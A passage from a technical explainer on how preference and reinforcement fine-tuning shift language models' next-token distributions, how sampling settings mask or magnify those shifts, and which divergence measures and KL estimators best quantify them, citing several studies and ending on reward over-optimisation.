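Truncated sampling removes much of the remaining effect. Price and colleagues mention that Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens and a recommended top-k setting of k = 20. The sampler then chooses from at most 20 tokens at each position. A change to one of the other 151,623 logits has no effect unless it lifts that token into the top 20. Otherwise, the 20 kept tokens have the same relative odds, so their rescaled probabilities don't change. Min-p sampling behaves the same way as long as the changed token stays below the threshold.

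Top-p sampling is slightly different, because its cut-off depends on the combined probability of the most likely tokens. In "The sky turned", top-p at 0.9 keeps only "dark" and "grey", which together have 90.6%. Suppose the logit of "seven" rises from −2 to −0.75, taking its probability from 0.4% to 1.5%. The sampler still discards "seven", but "dark" and "grey" now add up to only 89.6%, so it also keeps "red". "Red" now appears 9% of the time, up from zero, although its logit hasn't changed.

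A change that moves a token across the cut-off can have more effect than it would under plain sampling. With min-p at 0.1, "red" at 9.0% is above the cut-off of 6.6%. If its logit falls by 0.4, its probability drops to 6.2% and the cut-off rises to 6.8%. Plain sampling would then produce "red" about three fewer times per hundred draws, while min-p sampling would never produce it, which changes nine draws in a hundred.

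Under greedy decoding, a change in probabilities affects the output only if it changes the top token. In speculative decoding, according to *TVP* (2026), the large model accepts a drafted token with probability 1 − TV under sampling, but under greedy decoding only if the token matches its own top token. "Dark" could lose a third of its probability, falling from 66.2% to 44.4%, without changing the greedy output, because "grey" would still have only 40.1%. When two tokens are nearly tied for first, however, a tiny change can swap them, and greedy decoding then picks the other token every time.

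### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

The most detailed measurements of where training changes token probabilities come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not preference fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. The SimpleRL version used GRPO with fairly strict limits on each update. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability.

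Meng and colleagues sampled 32 responses from each trained model to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At every position in these responses, they compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69). It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

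These figures come from distributions truncated at top-p 0.7, the setting used for sampling. Truncation makes the two models' distributions identical wherever both give the same token at least 70% probability, so it could have exaggerated the similarity. Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison on AIME 2025 without truncation, and the vast majority of positions still showed almost no divergence.

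To test whether the few divergent positions explain the improvement in accuracy, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. They had the original model write the response, but used the trained model's token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also ran the test with the models' roles reversed. The table gives the results for AIME 2024. The counts exclude swaps where both models picked the same token.

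| Trained version | Model writing the response | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, replacing about 13 tokens per response with the SimpleRL model's choices raised the original model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own accuracy. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of these swaps, and it fell gradually when the original model's tokens replaced SimpleRL's, so the gains came from many separate token choices.

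When the original model wrote the response, over 90% of the tokens in each response were ones it would have written anyway at that point. The response therefore lacked any smaller changes training had made at those positions, yet it was about as accurate as the trained model's own. This supports the view that small changes in probability matter little, at least for accuracy on these problems.

The swaps also show that a single changed token can matter a lot. Most of the tokens swapped in from the original model were plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced, yet they still led to faulty reasoning. Swapping only the first few tokens where the two models diverged reduced accuracy, even though the trained model wrote the rest.

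Even where the trained model diverged from the original, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's top token was among the original model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the top token was the same and only its probability had changed. The models' lists of most likely tokens also overlapped. For lists of two or more tokens, the SimpleRL model shared over 80% of its tokens with the original on average, and the DAPO model shared slightly fewer.

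It is unclear how far this extends to preference fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B with supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model diverged from the original at many more positions than the DAPO version did, so fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. DPO, like supervised fine-tuning, often trains on text that the model didn't write, which is some reason to expect it to cause broader changes than reinforcement learning does.

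### Where preference fine-tuning changes a model

Early studies of chat models compared token ranks instead of probabilities. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, then looked up each chosen token's rank in the base model, before any fine-tuning. The token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were often stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Most words that carried the factual content of an answer ranked first in the base model too.

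These figures reflect the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, since Llama-2-7b-chat had gone through both. The study's other two pairs each compared an untuned model with one that had only supervised fine-tuning, and they showed similarly few low-ranked tokens. Ranks also don't show how much a token's probability changed. A token that goes from 35% to 95% can rank first both times, so greedy decoding picks it either way, but sampling picks it far more often at 95%.

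In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to isolate the preference stage. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with DPO on about 2,700 pairs of short biographies, in which the preferred version had fewer factual errors, and counted the tokens that ranked higher than before DPO. These tokens were almost three times as common when the model wrote biographies as when it answered open-ended questions on other topics. The measured size of a shift therefore depends on the prompts.

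The size of the shift also depends on position in the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model with its reference model on 1,000 instructions. At each position in the DPO model's responses, they sampled 1,000 tokens to estimate the KL divergence between the two models. The divergence was highest in the early tokens and fell considerably as the response continued. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar decline between untuned and chat models.

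Part of the decline occurs because these studies give both models an opening that the fine-tuned model wrote. Lin and colleagues observed that an untuned model could fluently complete an answer once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Low divergence late in a response means that the reference model would continue the text in much the same way, not that it would have written a similar response on its own. An average over many responses can also hide late changes in individual ones. Meng and colleagues found that, with reinforcement learning, sharp divergences appeared sporadically throughout a response.

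Qi and colleagues also ran a test similar to the token swaps. At each position, they sampled from the DPO model if the KL divergence exceeded a threshold and from the reference model otherwise. In a second version, the DPO model wrote a fixed number of opening tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. Both methods achieved higher reward for a given total divergence than blending the two models' probabilities at every position. A reward model scored the responses, so this is weaker evidence than accuracy on mathematics problems, but it suggests that many of the small differences late in a response add little to the gains from DPO training.

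In another experiment, Qi and colleagues cut off the end of every response in a preference dataset before training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with a standard set of answers, with a correction for length.

| Share of each response used in training | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45% |
| 100% | 24.90% |
| 50% | 25.19% |
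| 40% | 24.85% |
| 33% | 23.51% |
| 25% | 21.13% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 40% or so of each response, though the first quarter alone wasn't enough. Qi and colleagues caution that training on shortened responses may improve scores while moving the model further from what people value. The experiment can't rule this out, because its only judge was another language model.

### When an unlikely token gains a lot

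A falling probability can change only as many draws as the token had to begin with, so a token at 0.0001 can lose at most one draw in 10,000. A rising probability has no such limit. If one logit rises by δ and the others stay the same, the token's probability goes from p to

p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

| Initial probability | After a gain of 1 | After a gain of 5 | After a gain of 10 | Gain needed to reach 50% |
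|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00027 | 0.015 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000027 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

A gain of 5 makes the one-in-a-million token almost 150 times as likely, yet the model writes it only about once in 6,700 draws. A gain of 10 raises that to about once in 46 draws, which a reader would soon notice.

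DPO on single tokens could in principle produce gains this large. If the chosen token accounted for half of the 22-point gap that β = 0.1 can require, its logit would rise by 11, enough to raise its probability from one in a million to more than 5%.

Meng and colleagues measured how often training promotes an unlikely token. At positions where the DAPO model diverged clearly from the original, only about 5% of its top tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the original model, and with SimpleRL almost none did. We would expect this from reinforcement learning, since it only rewards tokens the model has sampled. Supervised fine-tuning can train on text from elsewhere, so it isn't limited in this way, and it promoted unlikely tokens more often than DAPO did. DPO may do the same when its responses come from other models or people.

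Promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, even though they are rare. Meng and colleagues note that the DAPO model makes more of them than the SimpleRL model and also gains more accuracy, although this doesn't establish that the promotions cause the gain. Clearly divergent positions make up at most 17% of a DAPO response, so the promotions affect less than 1% of its tokens. In a response of about 3,600 tokens, that could still be up to 30 promotions, which may be enough to affect accuracy, since 13 swaps brought the original model up to SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2025.

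Changes to many unlikely tokens can also add up. Suppose 150,000 tokens have an average probability of one in ten million, for a total of 1.5%. If training raises all their logits enough to double their odds against the other tokens, the total becomes about 3%. About 15 more draws in 1,000 then come from this group, though no single token is noticeably more common. Ji and colleagues link part of the incoherence in generated text to sampling from this long tail. Top-k sampling with k = 20 would discard almost all of the tail.

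Training that lowers the probability of an unlikely token can also change the probabilities of likely tokens, as in the squeezing effect. An unlikely token in the training data can therefore matter even when the probability it loses is too small to matter by itself.

### Rare faults in long texts

A small risk at each token adds up over a long text. If each token has a probability p of being a fault, such as a nonsense word or a switch to another language, the chance of at least one fault in n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

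| Fault probability per token | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1% | 10% | 78% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.0002 | 4% | 33% | 99.8% |

If each token has a 0.0001 probability of introducing a fault, 2% of 200-token answers contain a fault, but so do 95% of stories as long as those in Paech and colleagues' writing test. Doubling the probability to 0.0002 affects one more token in 10,000, but raises the average number of faults per story from three to six. A test on short answers could easily miss this increase.

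Price and colleagues use the same effect to prove that estimating the distance between two models can require many queries. They construct two models that write the same predictable token at almost every position. In a text of n tokens, each model has a chance of about 1/n at each position of drawing from a second distribution instead, and this second distribution differs between the models. Any single position looks almost identical in both models. But if the chance is exactly 1/n, about 63% of long texts include at least one draw from the second distribution, so whole texts can differ substantially.

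The table assumes that every token carries the same risk, whatever came before. Real faults may cluster on certain prompts, so that fewer texts contain faults but each of those texts contains more of them. One fault can also lead to others, because the model has to continue from text unlike its training data. Ji and colleagues argue that a model writing freely can get trapped in such text. Truncated sampling prevents these faults as long as the probabilities of the faulty tokens stay below the cut-off.

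### Rare outputs with severe consequences

A change too small to notice in ordinary use can still be serious if the output is harmful enough. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a dangerous reply to some request from 0.00001 to 0.001. The total variation distance due to this change is less than 0.001, and a tester who samples 100 replies has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. But a service that answers the request a million times would give about 1,000 dangerous replies instead of about 10. Someone who submits the request 1,000 times to get a dangerous reply would have a 63% chance of succeeding, up from 1%.

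The same arithmetic applies to rare outputs that are useful. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Halving the success rate per attempt lowers that chance to 12%, although the change in single-attempt accuracy would be almost impossible to detect.

Truncated sampling blocks rare tokens more reliably than rare responses. A response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. Each token passes a min-p threshold of 0.1, so the sampler can still produce the whole response.

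## How to measure how far a model has moved

When an unlikely token becomes even less likely, the text a model writes barely changes. Some measures of distribution shift still increase sharply, so two teams using different measures can disagree about which of two updates was bigger.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001 to the four possible tokens at one position. Change A swaps the first two probabilities. Change B divides the last probability by 1,000 and distributes the lost probability among the other three tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If we pair draws from the reference model and the changed model so that they match as often as possible, the tokens differ in three pairs out of ten under A and about one in 10,000 under B.

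| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.0001 |
| KL(tuned ‖ reference) | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| KL(reference ‖ tuned) | 0.21 | 0.0006 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.051 | 0.00003 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence after top-p 0.7 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Reference rank of the tuned model's top token | 2 | 1 |
| Change in entropy | 0 | −0.0009 |
| Mean absolute logit change | 0.35 | 1.73 |
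| The same, weighted by probability | 0.62 | 0.0003 |

By total variation, A is about 3,000 times larger than B. By mean absolute logit change, B is five times larger than A.

### Logit change

The mean absolute logit change is the absolute difference between each token's old and new logits, averaged over the vocabulary. Change A moves two logits by log 2, or 0.69, so the average over four tokens is 0.35. Change B moves one logit by log 1,000, or 6.9, so the average is 1.73. The average isn't weighted by probability, so a token the model samples once in 10,000 draws counts as much as one it samples six times in ten.

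The problem is worse with a vocabulary of realistic size. If training raises the chosen token's logit by 5, lowers the rejected token's by 5 and leaves the rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary unchanged, the mean absolute change is about 0.00007. If training instead moved every logit up or down by 0.1, the mean would be 0.1, about 1,500 times larger, although the odds between any two tokens would change by no more than about 22%.

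The raw measure also counts any constant added to every logit, even though the softmax cancels it. Comparing log-probabilities instead removes the constant and gives the same figures for A and B as in the table.

Logit changes are still useful for diagnosing a preference update when you look separately at the chosen token, the rejected token and all the others. If the second token is chosen and the first is rejected, change A raises the chosen logit by 0.69, lowers the rejected logit by 0.69 and leaves the others unchanged. If the first token is chosen and the last is rejected, change B lowers only the rejected logit, by 6.9. The gap between the chosen and rejected logits, which enters the DPO loss, grows by 1.4 under A and by 6.9 under B. By that measure B looks like the better-learned preference, even though it hardly affects what the model writes.

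For the other tokens, weighting each change by the token's average probability under the two models restores the order of A and B. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities alone would be a mistake, because it would give almost no weight to tokens that were very unlikely before training, even if training made them much more likely.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The order of the models in a KL divergence determines which model's probabilities weight the log-ratios. KL(tuned ‖ reference), which the RLHF objective penalises, uses the tuned model's probabilities, while KL(reference ‖ tuned) uses the reference model's. The two divergences are equal for change A because A is a swap. They differ by a factor of six for change B because KL(reference ‖ tuned) still weights the last token by its original probability.

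If fine-tuning instead multiplied the last token's probability by 1,000, from 0.0001 to 0.1, KL(tuned ‖ reference) would be 0.60 and KL(reference ‖ tuned) only 0.10. So KL(tuned ‖ reference) is more sensitive to unlikely tokens becoming likely, while KL(reference ‖ tuned) is more sensitive to likely tokens becoming unlikely. If the tuned model gave zero probability to any token the reference model could produce, KL(reference ‖ tuned) would be infinite.

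Many papers call KL(tuned ‖ reference) the "reverse" KL and KL(reference ‖ tuned) the "forward" KL, but the same labels can refer to other pairs of distributions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses them for the distance from a task's optimal policy, so that supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. The paper finds that supervised fine-tuning makes a model forget more, although reverse KL might be expected to do so because it is mode-seeking, which means it favours concentrating on one peak of a distribution over covering them all. In the paper's simplified experiments with bell curves, that expectation held when the initial model had a single peak and failed when it had several. Knowing which KL a training method minimises is therefore a poor substitute for measuring where the model ended up.

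In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which measure best predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and recorded how much worse it got at classifying clothing. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from that measure and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

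| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the output distributions on the new task, so a team can use this predictor without data from the old tasks. But a network that chooses among ten digits has no long tail of unlikely tokens, where the measures disagree most. In experiments with language models, the fit to KL(original ‖ tuned) was looser, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

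### Estimating KL from samples

At one position, a computer can calculate the KL by summing over the whole vocabulary. For whole responses it would have to sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. The simplest method is to sample responses from the tuned model, calculate log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each and take the average. This estimator, often called K1, is unbiased, which means it is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. For change A, the true value is 0.21, but one draw gives −0.69, 0 or +0.69. Three draws in ten give the negative value, even though the true KL can never be negative.

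A popular alternative is K3, which Schulman proposed in 2020. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled text,

K3 = r − 1 − log r

The added term, r − 1, averages zero over samples from the tuned model, so K3 is also unbiased in theory, and K3 can't be negative. It works well for change A, where each draw gives 0.31, 0.19 or 0. For change B, it gives nearly zero for three tokens and 992 for the last, which the tuned model draws once in ten million. A million draws would most likely miss that token, and the estimate would then be about 20,000 times too low.

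| Standard deviation of one draw | Change A (true KL 0.21) | Change B (true KL 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| K3 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

K3 estimates KL divergence poorly when the reference model assigns a text a much higher probability than the tuned model does. Preference training creates this gap whenever it sharply lowers the probability of a rejected response.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed this in GPT-2 after training it with DPO to write positive film reviews. They gave the model 512 openings of two to eight tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. They also tested their own estimator, which computes the exact next-token KL at every position in each sampled response and adds the results. This step, called Rao-Blackwellization, replaces a value that depends on which token was drawn with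 an average over all the tokens the model could have drawn. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | From 1 sample | From 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| K3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The problem with K3 came from samples that resembled negative reviews, to which GPT-2 had assigned high probability before fine-tuning. K3's average was also too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Missing a few rare samples with huge values would also lower the average.

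On GPT-2, the exact-per-position estimator has roughly half the variance of K1. It adds little computation because the sampler already has to compute the tuned model's next-token probabilities. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than K1's, and like K3 it can't go negative. The proof also applies to larger models, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to them, since GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

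When a developer uses a KL estimate as a training penalty, its gradient can be biased even if the estimate itself is unbiased. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each sampled response and how often the model samples that response. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a developer adds K1 to the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient on average.

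GRPO implementations typically add K3 to the loss, but its gradient isn't that of KL(tuned ‖ reference) either. At a single position, the gradient is the average of −r·∇log π over tokens sampled from the tuned model. Since r = π_ref/π, this equals −Σ π_ref·∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ tuned), so the run penalises the divergence in the opposite direction.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using either K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward made training collapse. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward produced better models. If a paper mentions only "a KL penalty", readers can't tell which of these four combinations it used.

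### Jensen-Shannon divergence, ranks and entropy

For two distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ m) + ½·KL(q ‖ m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, and its upper limit of log 2 keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average. It also stays defined when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. *Sparse but Critical* gives these three reasons for preferring it to KL divergence when comparing truncated distributions, or when memory limits how much of the vocabulary a program can store.

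Truncation can lower or raise the measured divergence. With top-p at 0.7, the sampler keeps only the first two tokens. Change B doesn't alter their relative odds, so the divergence is zero. With top-p at 0.5, the sampler keeps only the top token, which is different before and after change A. The truncated distributions then share no tokens, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, 0.69, and their KL divergence is infinite. These figures are correct, but they describe the model together with its sampler, so the sampler's settings belong next to them.

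Token ranks are simpler to compute. Lin and colleagues looked up how the base model ranked each token that a chat model produced. They call a position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses these categories to compare two ways of training a model to reason. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, compared with 95.1% and 0.2% after GRPO.

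Change A produces a marginal position because the tuned model's top token ranked second before tuning. Change B leaves every rank unchanged. But ranks don't show how much the probabilities changed. Moving two tokens from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% has the same effect on ranks as change A, though the total variation is only one-fifteenth as large. In the tail, where thousands of tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a token can rise hundreds of places without becoming noticeably more likely.

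Entropy is a different sort of quantity, because it describes one distribution at a time:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probabilities spread out. For the reference model in the example it is 0.899. Change A leaves it at 0.899, because swapping two probabilities doesn't change how spread out they are. A model could reverse all its preferences without any change in entropy, so entropy can't measure distance. It can show whether a shift affected confident or uncertain predictions. In *Sparse but Critical*, the positions that barely shifted were mostly ones where the model was already confident. DAPO, the less constrained reinforcement-learning method, also overturned some confident predictions, while SimpleRL mainly changed uncertain ones. Supervised fine-tuning left the model with much lower entropy than the original at the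 positions it changed.

### The text on which the models meet

All the per-position measures must be computed on some text, because a next-token distribution is always conditional on the text before it. The exact KL(tuned ‖ reference) requires text sampled from the tuned model, and KL(reference ‖ tuned) requires text from the reference model.

The measured KL can differ many times over depending on which model's text it is averaged over. Suppose the tuned model opens 90% of its replies with an apology and the reference model opens 10% that way. Suppose also that the next-token KL between them is 0 after an apology and 1 after any other opening. The average KL at that position is then 0.1 on the tuned model's text and 0.9 on the reference model's text. The reference model's text can also give the lower figure. If training has created a loop in which the tuned model repeats itself, the reference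 model's text may never lead into that loop, and an average over that text will miss the fault.

Because human-written text stays the same for every model and checkpoint, it suits comparisons over the course of training and benchmarks that score fixed answers. But neither model would necessarily write such text, so averaging over it does not give the KL divergence between the models' responses in either direction.

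If a team samples at temperature 0.6 and then averages the log-ratios of the full distributions, the result doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction, because the samples come from neither model's full distribution. Plain sampling at temperature 1 avoids this.

### What a per-token average hides

KL adds up over a response, so dividing by the number of tokens hides the effect of length. Suppose fine-tuning first gives a KL of 0.02 per token on 200-token replies, for a total of 4. Further training halves the per-token KL to 0.01 but lengthens the replies to 800 tokens, so the total doubles to 8. Judged by the average alone, the model would seem to have moved back towards its reference. This example is realistic because preference training often changes the length of replies.

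An average also can't distinguish many small changes from a few large ones, but percentiles can. A 1,000-token response with a KL of 0.02 at every position has the same average as one with a KL of 2 at ten positions and zero elsewhere. *Sparse but Critical* gives a real example by comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO under different limits on how far an update could raise a token's probability. The tighter limit produced fewer shifted positions, but the largest shifts were larger.

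Sorting by word doesn't help much either. In the same study, "the" was among the most common tokens at strongly shifted positions, yet the distribution had hardly changed in most places where "the" occurred. The model's choices shifted at particular points in an argument.

### Supervised and reinforcement-trained models compared

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both KL and rank shift in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers. They compared each trained model with the original on mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval).

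| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL on MATH-500 | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL on IFEval | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average rank shift | 10.6 | 0.98 |

The supervised model here learned from solutions without a long chain of reasoning. By both measures, it moved further than the reinforcement-trained model, four times as far on mathematics and fifteen times as far on instructions. The supervised model moved almost as far on prompts unlike its training data as it did on mathematics, while the reinforcement-trained model moved much less on such prompts.

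It is harder to say how much of this comes from the training method, because the supervised run had a learning rate 50 times higher (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶), which should move a model further under any method. Huan and colleagues don't state the direction of the KL divergence. An average rank shift of 10.6 could mean a shift of about ten places at every position or about a thousand places at one position in a hundred.

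They also count shifted tokens in individual replies. On one algebra puzzle, the reinforcement-trained model shifted 15 tokens and a supervised model trained on long reasoning shifted 390. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. Part of the difference is length, because the supervised model's replies were far longer, and its email reply ran to more than 3,000 tokens of repetition. All of these models were trained on mathematics, so the figures don't show how far DPO on ordinary preference pairs would move a model.

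### Measures that need only samples

A phrase-frequency ratio can be calculated from a model's output without access to its probabilities. It divides how often the model uses a phrase by how often people use it in comparable text. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on web documents with supervised learning, then compared its output with held-out documents of the same kind. At temperature 0.8, the model used capitalized "The" 90% more often than people did, "was" 49% more often and "is" 44% more often. Rosmine is promoting a proprietary training method, so the measurements of ordinary models deserve more trust than the claims for the method.

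Ratios weight rare phrases heavily, as logit changes do. The L2 distance between word frequencies, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, weights common words heavily. If "the" rises from 5% to 6% of all words, its squared difference is about 10,000 times that of a phrase that rises from one to 100 occurrences per million words, although readers would notice the phrase first. In Rosmine's data, ten very common tokens accounted for 87% of the squared distance. KL divergence between word counts also works poorly, because words that happen to occur in one sample and not in the other dominate it.

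Word counts miss changes of subject and emphasis. Embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together, can capture some of these. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of texts, x and y, using a similarity k that is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.5 between human texts, 0.8 between a model's texts, and 0.6 between a human text and a model text, then MMD² is 0.5 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.1. It would be zero if the two sets had the same distribution of embeddings, but the texts could still differ in ways the embedding leaves out, such as one overused phrase.

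The Fréchet distance also uses embeddings, but it assumes that each set follows a normal distribution, which text embeddings generally don't. MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. It couldn't distinguish the models in Rosmine's tests, where they all scored between 0.996 and 0.997 out of 1.

Sampling temperature can change these measures as much as training does. Word frequencies came closest to human text at temperature 1, but 36% of the texts generated at that temperature contained stray non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts. MMD was best at lower temperatures, but at 0.7 more than half of the generated texts had three consecutive sentences starting with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. A team that tunes against a single distance could therefore introduce a fault that the distance doesn't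 measure.

A model's distance from human text also doesn't measure how far it has moved from its reference model. Fine-tuning could move a model far from its reference while bringing it closer to human text, or alter it without changing its distance from human text. Measuring the shift requires samples from both the reference model and the fine-tuned one.

### What to report

A team that holds the weights of both models can cover the main risks with four measurements:

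- KL(tuned ‖ reference) for whole responses, sampled from the tuned model at temperature 1 without truncation and computed exactly at each position. The report should give the prompts, the number of samples and the standard error, and the response lengths before and after training.
- Total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence at each position, with the share of positions above a stated threshold and the 99th percentile, on the full distributions and again with the sampler settings that users get.
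- The same per-position figures on text from the reference model, to catch what the tuned model has stopped writing.
- Changes in log-probability for chosen, rejected and other tokens on held-out preference pairs, with the other tokens weighted by probability.

A team with only API access needs to sample the old and new versions on the same prompts and at the same settings. It can then report response lengths, the phrases whose frequency changed most, how many times more or less often those phrases appear than in human text, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of samples. Splitting the old version's samples in half and measuring the MMD between the halves shows how large a distance arises by chance. The team should also count visible faults and state how many texts it checked. If none of 2,000 texts contains a fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate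 is still about one in 670.

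## How much preference gain a given shift buys

Even with a perfect reward function, each further unit of KL divergence raises the average reward by less than the one before. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the optimal model at β = 1 gained 0.56 in average reward with a KL divergence of 0.30. Lowering β to 0.5 added 0.53 to the reward and 0.76 to the KL. Lowering it further to 0.1 added 0.41 to the reward and 1.24 to the KL.

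The formula for π_opt explains this pattern. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward across the reference model's responses. When β is large, the gain in average reward is about σ²/β and the KL is about σ²/(2β²), so

gain ≈ σ·√(2·KL)

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the relation is exact at every β.

No training method can get more reward for the same KL than π_opt does. Most get less, because they optimise an imperfect stand-in for quality, such as a reward model's score or a finite set of preference pairs. True quality rises at first, then flattens, and can fall while the stand-in keeps improving. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

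### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Drawing this curve with human judgments would take a very large number of them, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

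They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and changes no weights. Its KL from the reference model depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking the reference model's responses by score on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at u by n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses is the KL above. With natural logarithms, the KL is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. The formula assumes a continuous range of scores. In general it is an upper bound, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents it as one.

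Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

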